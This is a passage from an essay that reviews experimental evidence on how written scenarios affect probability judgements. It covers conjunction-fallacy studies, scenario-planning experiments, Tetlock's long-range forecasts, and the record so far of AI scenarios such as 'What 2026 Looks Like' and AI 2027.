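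Asking for numbers helped much less when each person saw only one of the two groups. In a later experiment that Collins describes, some Stanford students estimated both how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, and 64% of them obeyed the rule. Other students estimated only one of these numbers, and those asked about feminist bank tellers gave significantly higher estimates than those asked about bank tellers. Gigerenzer replied that none of these students had contradicted themselves, since none had answered both questions. Kahneman and Tversky answered that a drug trial can show that one drug works better than another, even though no patient has taken both.

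Their argument was the stronger one, and it also applies to scenarios. Someone who reads only one story of decline is like a student who sees only the feminist bank tellers, because nothing on the page prompts a comparison with the other ways the same ending, or a different one, could come about.

Another objection, which Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig made in 1999, is that people may take "probable" in an everyday sense such as "plausible" or "believable", and in that sense the feminist bank teller may be a good answer. This is probably true of some participants, but it can't explain all the errors, because Tversky and Kahneman also found them in a game whose instructions didn't mention probability. Players chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it came up in repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the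 same sequence with an extra green at the front. The shorter sequence has to appear whenever the longer one does, but 65% of those who played for real money chose the longer one, whose share of greens was closer to the die's.

Even if Hertwig and Gigerenzer are partly right, readers of scenarios can still be misled. A person who takes "probable" to mean "plausible" will give a good story a high rating, and someone else may later treat that rating as a probability.

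In 2001 Hertwig and Kahneman tested some of their disagreements together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They still found the error in some questions about numbers of people, and the two sides interpreted the results differently. More recent work has found the error outside character sketches and written stories. In 2020 Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues showed people videos of simple physical scenes, and the viewers rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone.

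Gigerenzer's stronger complaint seems to be that Tversky and Kahneman explained too little about how people reach these judgements, and Collins considers this Gigerenzer's best argument. Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and Selena Russo offered a more precise account in 2013, arguing that a detail misleads people when the evidence supports it, even if the detail isn't very likely in itself. When people are told that somebody has a degree in violin performance, they are more tempted to add that this person gives music lessons than that this person owns an umbrella, though umbrellas are extremely common.

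On this account, a detail is more likely to mislead readers when the rest of the scenario makes it seem probable. Few readers will be misled by being told that it rained in London in 2031. The claim that a ministry quietly closed its public consultation office after automating its staff could mislead more of them because it fits the story so far, even though it is much less likely to be true.

### Experiments with texts about AI

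Recent experiments on AI have mostly measured attitudes, and their results are mixed. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly assigned AI experts one of four texts. One came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future of AI, and another was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. The experts rated statements about AI safety before and after reading, and no text had a clear effect on their ratings. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But only 87 experts continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect.

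People who know less about the subject may change their estimates more readily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people at Harvard who heard Soares give a short talk on the danger of advanced AI and then discuss objections with Kestin. The survey asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies continued largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

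This is weak evidence about stories because the talk made an argument rather than telling a story, the audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. People may also have raised their answers because they knew what the speaker believed. But the difference between newcomers and experts is what we would expect if explanations most affect people who haven't already thought of them.

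Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, the participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and trusted safety testing less. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI, and it favoured no change in their views on whether AI would replace human workers. The articles may therefore have made readers more pessimistic without changing what they expected to happen. However, the study had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without reading about AI.

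Putting an early date on a threat is one of the most common ways to make a scenario specific, but it doesn't seem to make people much more alarmed by itself. UC Merced describes a March 2024 survey in which people read that AI capable of threatening their jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given earlier dates were not significantly more alarmed.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two more experiments, on stories about other risks, using a system that helps people write about their own lives in an imagined future. In the first experiment, 1,007 participants were given a future in which cuts to science funding had delayed a doctor's appointment by 14 months. In the second, 894 participants were given one in which a cyberattack on satellites disrupted everyday life. Compared with people who read a ready-made story on the same subject, the writers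 felt that the risk was closer to their own lives, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. Their support for related policies rose by only 0.16 in the first but by 0.54 in the second, perhaps because people already had firmer views about science funding.

The researchers did not ask how likely the events were, and a risk can feel close without seeming more probable. But their participants' comments suggest that detail can weaken a story. The 14-month wait was the second most common theme both in what worked and in what didn't, because it helped some people picture the problem and struck others as absurd. One person found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some writers also got so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy, which could easily happen in a story that follows one family through a long economic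 decline.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a small pilot study, recruited 42 people from an online channel for readers of LessWrong, a discussion site, and randomly assigned about half of them to consider a crisis between the United States and China over AI. All the participants estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. Those who had first considered the crisis gave higher estimates (p = 0.04), though this is weak evidence from so few people. The result raises the possibility that a frightening story can make people expect a stronger response to the danger. A story of slow decline might then raise readers' estimates of both the danger and the resistance to it, with no obvious effect on their estimate of the outcome.

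### From one sentence to a long narrative

The conjunction experiments are good evidence that a plausible cause can make a combination of events seem more probable than the outcome alone. They are weaker evidence about how a scenario affects its readers. Few people who finish the Citrini scenario will wonder how probable the entire story is. They are more likely to wonder whether a crisis of that general kind will happen. The Istanbul experiment did not test this, because none of the forecasters who read about Poland then estimated the chance of a diplomatic break, whatever its cause. The studies of unpacking and imagination are more relevant because they measure changes in the estimate for the outcome itself, but they used short descriptions and familiar subjects.

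The experiments also can't show which estimate was wrong. The forecasters' figures of 0.14% and 0.47% are inconsistent, but perhaps those who saw only the diplomatic break gave too low a number because they hadn't thought of Poland. Similarly, someone who becomes more worried about AI after reading a story may be correcting an earlier failure of imagination. To find out, we would need to know how often such worries turn out to be justified.

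One also cannot calculate the effect of a long story by compounding the effect of one detail. In the three forecasting problems, adding a single cause multiplied the estimate by between 1.4 and 3.4. If twenty causes each did that, readers would judge almost any long story to be certain. A longer story gives readers more to doubt, and conflicting details can make it less believable. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a man who was bored by music and played jazz for a hobby, people correctly judged the combination less probable than either part.

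Even so, the error may grow with the story's length. Suppose a reader gives the first step of a story a 10% chance, and each of the next nine steps has an 80% chance given the earlier ones. The whole story then has a probability of about 1.3%. If the later details made the story neither more nor less convincing to the reader, who still gave it about a 10% chance at the end, that estimate would be more than seven times too high.

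The error rates can't be applied to AI scenarios either, because Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce mistakes and said that the results were not an unbiased estimate of how common such mistakes are. The methods that reduced errors may transfer better. In the version of the heart-attack problem that used percentages, asking people first to estimate the share of men over 55 cut the error rate from 65% to 31%. Scenario writers could similarly ask readers to estimate how likely the ending is by any route, and then how likely each main step is, before they estimate the likelihood of the whole story.

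## Experiments with people who build or read several scenarios

A single vivid story may mislead people about how likely its ending is, and intuitive-logics planners rely on several stories with different endings to correct this. But a second story has persuasive details of its own, so readers may overrate both futures.

### Wider ranges and better forecasts

Many tests of scenario exercises measure overconfidence. A researcher asks each person for a best guess and a 90% range, which the person thinks has a 90% chance of containing the right answer. People whose 90% ranges contain the answer only half the time are overconfident and should give wider ones.

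Wider ranges are not always better. Suppose unemployment turns out to be 7%. A range of 4% to 6% misses it. Ranges of 3% to 8% and 0% to 40% both contain it, but the second is too wide to be useful to a finance ministry. One standard way to score a 90% range is to add its width to 20 times the distance by which it misses, with lower scores being better. The first range scores 2 + 20 × 1 = 22, the second scores 5 and the third scores 40. Widening a range does not improve the best guess. Someone who guessed 5% and then widened the range around it would be more honest about the uncertainty, but the guess would still be two points too low.

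In *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993), MBA students forecast things they had chosen themselves, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave ranges before and after a scenario exercise. The exercise widened their ranges. Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. Overconfident people leave extreme outcomes out of their ranges, and a detailed story makes such an outcome seem more likely, partly through the conjunction fallacy.

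This could work, but the two biases may not be the same size. Suppose an outcome deserves a probability of 10% and a manager gives it 2%. A story that raises the manager's estimate to 10% corrects it, but one that raises it to 30% replaces an error of 8 percentage points with an error of 20. The width of the students' ranges can't show which happened.

Another experiment seemed to find the opposite. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues suggest in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014) that the results may differ because Schoemaker had no control group, or because his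 students knew more about what they were forecasting. The two findings may also be compatible, since people can be more confident in a best guess while accepting a wider range around it.

### When every branch seems likely

Tetlock tested scenario exercises on political experts and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory. One might expect imagining alternative futures to make hedgehogs more like foxes and help them forecast better.

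The experts imagined various ways Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop. The economist Bryan Caplan described the results in a post for Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, an expert's probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. After it, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Tetlock thought the experts had started with a vague idea of Canada breaking up and then pictured particular ways it could happen, such as Quebec leaving and Alberta drawing closer to the United States. Each seemed reasonable, and it became hard to keep the others in mind. Support theory predicts this effect when somebody names the parts of a possibility.

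Experts were more prone to the error than people who knew less about the subject, and foxes were more prone to it than hedgehogs, according to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*. The error was larger for futures that involved change than for those in which things stayed the same, and it grew as the scenarios became more detailed. Foxes who specialised in the topic were affected most, though they are the people one would normally most want to consult. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss unfamiliar futures, which made them less prone to the error in this case.

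Scaling the probabilities to add up to 100% doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose an expert begins by giving Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. After the exercise, the expert gives 70% to staying together, and the various kinds of break-up add up to 88%. Dividing by the total of 158% gives 44% and 56%, so the expert now rates a break-up as more likely than not, without any new evidence. When Tetlock confronted the experts with their inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had formed during the exercise.

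The exercises also seem to have made forecasts less accurate, because they led experts to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence of error than the 158% total, because Tetlock covered only two topics, and if Canada had broken up, the same inflated estimates would have looked like foresight. The total is a mistake whatever Canada does, since only one of the outcomes can happen and their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

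Software can now produce many more scenarios. *Polyscene* (2026) describes a system that writes one for every combination of events it can reach within a set budget. This could reveal futures that a workshop with four stories would miss, but readers who judged each story separately might assign probabilities that add up to far more than 1.

Training may reduce the problem. In the forecasting tournament that Tetlock later helped run, some participants received less than an hour of training a year in developing scenarios. In *Better forecasting*, Collins calls the tournament's training a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases improved their decisions. The scenario training covered drivers of change and best and worst cases, but it also taught people that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%, so it is hard to know how much the scenarios themselves contributed.

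### Experts with real decisions to advise on

Phadnis and colleagues ran one-day workshops for American transport agencies that were deciding which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years. The participants included company executives and government planners, and they knew that the agencies would use their advice.

A few days beforehand, each expert recommended for or against every proposed investment and stated their confidence. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to one of three or four scenarios, keeping the mix of organisations similar in each group. Each group read about its scenario, watched a video about it and discussed what the region would need if it came about. Each expert then divided 100 points among the investments by how useful each would be in that scenario, vetoed one to three as wasteful, and answered the original questions again. After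 lunch, everyone learned about all the scenarios and answered the questions a third time.

Seeing several scenarios did not change the experts' average confidence. At an ocean port, it was 81% both before and after, even though 198 of 285 judgements had changed. Some of those judgements would probably have changed anyway, since people rarely give identical answers to a long questionnaire twice, and the study had no control group from which to estimate how many.

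The experts' answers after seeing only one scenario are more revealing. When experts at the port changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% for all investments. For investments that were wasteful in their scenario, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. The experts' advice about the next 30 years therefore depended partly on which scenario they happened to receive. The effect may be somewhat exaggerated, because the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful, and people like to be consistent. Experts who had been certain of a judgement at the start were much less likely to change it (37%, against 71% overall).

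In a third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside and decide later. After the experts had considered several scenarios, the share of answers favouring the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%, and the share favouring the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%.

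This is probably the best evidence for the intuitive-logics school, because its planners care more about what people decide than about what they predict. But flexibility has drawbacks, and nobody will know for decades whether the experts chose well. A region with a failing bridge, for example, may do better to commit to replacing it. The experts may also have guessed which answer the exercise was meant to encourage, since they had just spent a day discussing uncertainty and the questionnaire described how flexible each option was.

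Phadnis and colleagues found little other evidence about how scenarios affect managers' judgement. In a 2013 experiment by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, scenario planning made students less sensitive to how a problem was worded, and they rated their own decisions as better. A 2001 field study linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but successful firms may be more likely to pay for it.

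### Best and worst cases side by side

Accuracy is easier to test when researchers know the right answer. In *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students graphs of weekly demand for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the following week's demand. The researchers had invented the figures, making demand for every product vary randomly from week to week around an average of 125 units.

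One group saw only the graphs. Two others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, which were mild for one group and strong for the other. Students without scenarios missed the true average of 125 by a mean of 16.9 units, compared with 24.3 for those with mild scenarios and 23.4 for those with strong ones. A commercial forecasting program missed by 10.7. The students with scenarios also made worse decisions than those without about how much of each product to make.

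The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. Each student estimated the chance that demand would fall within 5% of their forecast, and the researchers used this to calculate the standard deviation the student expected. The true standard deviation was 12.5 units for half of the products and 25 for the rest. The students' answers implied about 5 or 6 on average, regardless of their group or how erratic the graph was.

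The students seem to have believed whichever story matched the latest figure and discounted the other, rather than letting the good and bad stories cancel out. If demand had just risen by chance, the optimistic scenario gave them a reason to think the rise was real. Similarly, a reader who sees a hopeful story and a bleak one about AI in a week of large layoffs may think the layoffs confirm the bleak one.

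The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage because the researchers had generated the demand figures independently of the stories. Paying attention to the stories could only make the students' forecasts worse, whereas a real scenario may contain useful information. But the students could still have learned from the contrasting pairs that demand was uncertain, and they did not. In an earlier experiment, published in 1987, Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol similarly found that optimistic, pessimistic and middling scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate.

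Seeing an opposite scenario can also change how people interpret the one they are given. In two further experiments, reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) asked people to forecast product demand or a stock index, assuming that a particular scenario came true. People who had also seen the opposite scenario were more confident and made more extreme forecasts, better for the best case or worse for the worst case, than people who had seen only one. This is a mistake, because knowing what would happen in a boom doesn't help anyone judge how bad a slump would be. Planners who want their scenarios to be far apart might welcome the wider gap, but it came from the contrast between the stories, not from evidence.

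*Forecasting* (2020), a review of research in the field, concludes that researchers still need to find out when scenarios improve accuracy.

### Asking for surprises

In one step of intuitive-logics planning, planners choose two extreme but plausible outcomes. Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether people would consider more extreme outcomes if the instructions asked for "surprising" ones instead.

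They hoped this would create what they call an expectation for surprises, which means being prepared for outcomes beyond what past experience and present knowledge suggest, even though nobody can list them all in advance. In the experiment, this preparedness showed up as more extreme high and low estimates.

The 264 participants, recruited online, all had degrees but were not experts. After a short training session, they studied diagrams of what might affect deaths from COVID-19 in England and house prices in the United Kingdom. The diagram for deaths, for example, linked the strength of vaccine immunity and the amount of social contact to case numbers, and then to hospital admissions and deaths. Participants saw one version that led to a high outcome and another that led to a low one. They also saw the latest figures, which were 2,989 deaths in August 2021 and a median house price of £264,244.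 They then gave a high and a low value for deaths six months later and for house prices a year later. Some were told to give surprising values, some plausible ones and some probable ones.

Each participant saw a simple diagram for one subject and a more complex one for the other. The averages below weight the two kinds of diagram equally.

| Values requested | House prices, low to high | Monthly COVID-19 deaths, low to high |
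|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £191,000 to £385,000 | 1,800 to 26,900 |
| Plausible | £222,000 to £313,000 | 1,500 to 8,900 |
| Probable | £232,000 to £307,000 | 1,500 to 6,600 |

For house prices, the gap between the high and low values was about twice as wide when participants were asked for surprising values as when they were asked for plausible ones, a fairly large difference of 0.66 standard deviations. For deaths, the difference was only 0.29 standard deviations, and a few enormous estimates probably account for much of the difference between the averages. This result was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.03) but would narrowly have missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test. Asking for plausible rather than probable values made little difference, though it widened the gap slightly for house prices. The more complex diagrams had no clear effect.

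The participants had some understanding of what "plausible" means. In a questionnaire at the end, those who had been asked for plausible values tended to distinguish a compelling story with coherent causes from strong evidence that an event will happen, but this distinction had little effect on the numbers they gave.

The wider ranges are weak evidence of a benefit, because a surprising value is by definition one people don't expect. Someone who names £385,000 as a surprisingly high house price may think it no more likely than before. The researchers could have asked another group for a value with only a 1% chance of being exceeded. If that group had given equally extreme answers, planners could have got the same benefit from probabilities. The paper also doesn't compare the estimates with what later happened, so it can't show whether the extra width was useful. The participants worked alone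 for about 20 minutes, whereas a real exercise may take a group several days.

Even so, changing one word is easy, and it could help a planning team that keeps producing timid scenarios. It may help less with slow decline, because asking for surprises is likely to make people think of crashes and sudden jumps.

### What the results mean for the two schools

Whether several stories correct a bias depends on the bias. They may help people who consider too narrow a range of outcomes, as Schoemaker's students did. But they can make people worse at judging how likely each outcome is, because people may raise their estimate for each story without lowering it for the others.

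None of these experiments shows that scenarios improve long-range forecasts. The students in the demand experiment forecast only one week ahead. Kuhn and Sniezek's students looked 50 years ahead and the transport experts 30, but those studies measured confidence and advice because nobody could yet check the answers. Tetlock's exercises and the demand experiment measured accuracy, which got worse in both.

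Planners who use intuitive logics can reply that they never aimed to improve forecasts, and the transport workshops support their claim that scenarios change decisions. But these planners also say that a set of stories keeps people from mistaking a plausible future for a probable one. Tetlock's experts made roughly that mistake about several futures at once.

Tetlock's results give the school a good argument against collecting probabilities at the end of a workshop, when people have just spent hours imagining each future. But he could discover the error only because he had asked for numbers. If his experts had just called each future plausible, they might have been equally misled without anyone noticing.

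A better procedure would be to ask for the probability of the outcome before anyone reads or writes a story about it, preferably from people who won't work on the stories. Scoblic and Tetlock's later proposal partly does this by having planners write the scenarios and forecasters answer short questions about them. If a planner's estimate of the probability that people will lose most of their influence over government rises from 20% to 35% during a workshop, the planner should be able to name the fact or argument that justifies the increase.

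## How long-range forecasts and written AI scenarios have turned out

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the accuracy of forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, which nobody could fully check until 2022. Few other studies score forecasts over so long a period, and the detailed stories about AI that anyone has graded are all much more recent.

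### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

A slow-motion variable is a quantity or status that changes rarely or gradually over decades. Tetlock and colleagues used two: whether a country officially declares that it has nuclear weapons, backed by a test explosion, and whether its borders change. They wanted questions that were harder than whether Iceland would build a bomb but easier than who would be the American president in 25 years. Over 25 years, 12% of their nuclear questions and 23% of their border questions ended in a change.

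Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group specialised in nuclear proliferation. Nine of the 1997 group specialised in secession and border disputes, which Tetlock asked about only that year. On each topic he compared the specialists with the other participants, who were mostly highly educated generalists. Participants gave the probability that each event would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years, in steps of 10 percentage points. They spent about a minute on each country.

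The researchers scored the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Someone who gives 90% to an event scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. That is easy to beat when most countries stay as they are, so the researchers added two harder comparisons. One always predicts no change, and the other gives every country the average rate of change for the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

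| Topic and period | Specialists | Generalists | Average rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

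Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. When forecasters put the chance of a declaration above 50%, specialists were wrong 23% of the time and generalists 45%.

Specialists were no better than generalists at forecasting border changes. Over 25 years, specialists assigned a probability of 37% to the changes that happened and generalists assigned 41%, while both assigned 14% to those that didn't. Errors also grew about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead. One explanation the researchers consider is that the requirements for a bomb follow from well-understood engineering, whereas political scientists have no equally firm principles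 about what breaks up a country.

Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' success on nuclear weapons rests on very few events. One forecaster was very accurate, writing in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. The specialists kept their lead even when the researchers counted only the countries that went on to declare as hard cases. But three countries in one period of history are too few to show that specialists can usually forecast 25 years ahead.

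In 1997 the same specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the generalists put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because no war came, but a single nuclear weapon used in combat would have reversed the ranking.

Tetlock and colleagues say they chose questions to give forecasters a realistic chance of success. A country's nuclear status also changes abruptly, on a date everyone can agree on, so skill at forecasting it may not carry over to forecasting a gradual loss of influence.

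### How a small risk adds up

Tetlock's participants had to judge cumulative risk, the chance that something happens at least once over a long period. If an event has a probability f in each period and the periods are independent, it fails to happen in any of T periods with a probability of (1 − f)^T. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^T

Tetlock and colleagues use the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. Over a century, the chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%.

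People make several mistakes when they estimate the risk over a century from a yearly risk of 1%. Some add the yearly figures, which gives 100% for a century and an impossible 150% for a century and a half. Others average them and conclude that the risk for the whole century is still 1%. Still others start from the estimate for the first period and adjust it too little.

The researchers used each participant's five-year estimate to calculate the later estimates it implied. If the risk stays constant, someone who says 20% for five years should say 36% for ten and 67% for 25. Participants' answers differed from this formula by 8 percentage points on average, and from the results of adding up the five-year risks by 10. Those who started at 10% or higher tended to give later estimates lower than the formula gives. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula.

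The answer scale may have hidden some risks. Participants had to round any probability below 5% to zero, and 65% of all answers were zeros. A 3% risk in every five-year period adds up to 14% over 25 years, but someone who rounded the five-year risk to zero may also answer zero for the 25 years.

The formula assumes that the yearly risk is known and constant. Suppose instead there is an even chance that the yearly risk is zero and an even chance that it is 2%. The average is still 1% a year, but the chance of the event within a century is about 43% instead of 63%. In a story of slow decline, the risk would also probably change over time. Compounding today's yearly risk will give too low a total if each loss of influence makes the next one easier, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, and too high a total if people grow alarmed and resist.

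### A story about 2026, written in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. He later became the lead author of AI 2027.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims about the story's first three years, 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 claims entirely right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The share entirely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The grader spent only about an hour on the verdicts and relied mostly on intuition, so another grader might well change several of them. Even so, the result is remarkable for a story its author offered as one way things could go.

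Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that most of Kokotajlo's technical claims held up and most of his political and cultural ones did not. Kokotajlo foresaw that text-predicting programs would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while they reason, and then agents working in teams. He was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024, and he named 2026 as the year of the AI assistant. But he also expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological versions, one of them for a coalition of Mormons and other Christians.

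Kokotajlo explains how he made his predictions about technology and politics in an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). For technology, he kept asking what the obvious next step would be. For politics, he noticed that many technology companies in 2021 leaned left in how they moderated discussion. He assumed that this would continue, that AI would make moderation more effective, and that conservatives would leave and build their own internet. Instead, the companies moderated less, some switched political sides, and Elon Musk bought Twitter.

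An obvious next step in engineering usually stays available until someone takes it, but a political trend can provoke people into ending it, so predicting that the trend will continue is much riskier.

The division between technology and politics isn't perfect. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China, though he predicted this for 2024 and it happened in 2022. He also made mistakes about physical production, expecting new chip factories to open sooner than they did and the chip shortage to ease in 2024.

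Political and cultural claims are also harder to grade. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about AI persuasion, but that its effect could be anything from negligible to as large as he had feared. The people who run networks of fake accounts know more about the effect but don't publish papers on it. So a forecaster who predicts that the public will slowly lose its independence of mind may never find out whether they were right.

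### AI 2027 so far

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said they were aiming for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, and they filled the scenario with figures that readers could check. In February 2026 two of them published a first assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). They compared the pace of real events with the scenario's for each figure, and estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall.

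The scenario's individual predictions varied a good deal in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, would reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, a valuation OpenAI reached in October. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly higher than the predicted $18 billion.

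Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category and got about 65%. Counting every prediction equally would have given about 75%. By the summer of 2026, with more data, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

Critics have questioned whether the average covers what matters most. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up AI research, which scored only 17% in the February assessment. Kokotajlo and his co-author Lifland replied that the score was so low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping at publication. Kokotajlo thinks the speed-up has grown about as steeply as expected, but from a lower starting point. This is a reasonable defence of their forecast of the trend, but it also means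 they misjudged where things stood when they published. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so both the forecast and the grade are partly guesswork.

The scenario has done worse on politics. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and concentrates its computing power by the middle of 2026, which has not happened. The AI Futures Project says its biggest forecasting error was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey it chose to measure this showed no increase, although the project thinks AI has become more prominent in other ways.

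Mistakes like these can't be summarised as a pace. We can say that revenue or test scores are rising at 80% of the expected speed because they are moving in the expected direction, but a government that has not merged its companies may do so a year later, or never.

The most dramatic events in AI 2027 are also still to come. The scenario has so far been roughly right about a period in which familiar trends continued. This should make readers take its technical forecasts more seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about how governments would behave once AI had surpassed human researchers.

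A third detailed account, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, has a similar weakness. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its eight major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The prediction it rates as wrong, that open-source models would fade, matters for the essay's argument about geopolitics.

### Who underestimated AI

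Over the past two years, the common instinct to discount dramatic stories about technology has led to poor forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but were still too cautious. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

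The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI had reached 94% by September.

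Forecasts about the wider economy have had mixed results. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have a large effect on employment or gross domestic product by now. Quick adoption and sales have therefore not yet been much of a guide to wages, which matter more to the gradual disempowerment thesis.

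Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, although they were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. On SWE-bench Verified, the same respondents expected 88%, but the best model scored 81%. Forecasters also seem to have learned from their mistakes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026.

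### AI systems as forecasters

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, such as which party will win the next election. Specialised systems do best, but general-purpose models are only about six months behind. A government that would once have paid superforecasters thousands of dollars and waited weeks for an answer can now get one cheaply.

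A government worried about slow decline would mostly need answers to other kinds of question, such as how a tax on automated businesses would change the chance of a collapse in wages. That question is both conditional and causal. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute around late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI had since improved but was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions.

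Causal forecasts are even harder to check, because nobody can rerun a country's history with a different tax. The institute's researchers are instead using the strategy game *Freeciv*, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. This would show whether a system can tell causes from coincidences in a game, though real politics is harder to predict.

AI forecasters haven't had time to build a 25-year record either. Testing one on Tetlock's old questions would prove little, because a model trained on accounts of North Korea's first nuclear test can't be fairly judged on forecasting it from 1988. Like people, AI forecasters have also had difficulty predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

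### How selection distorts the record

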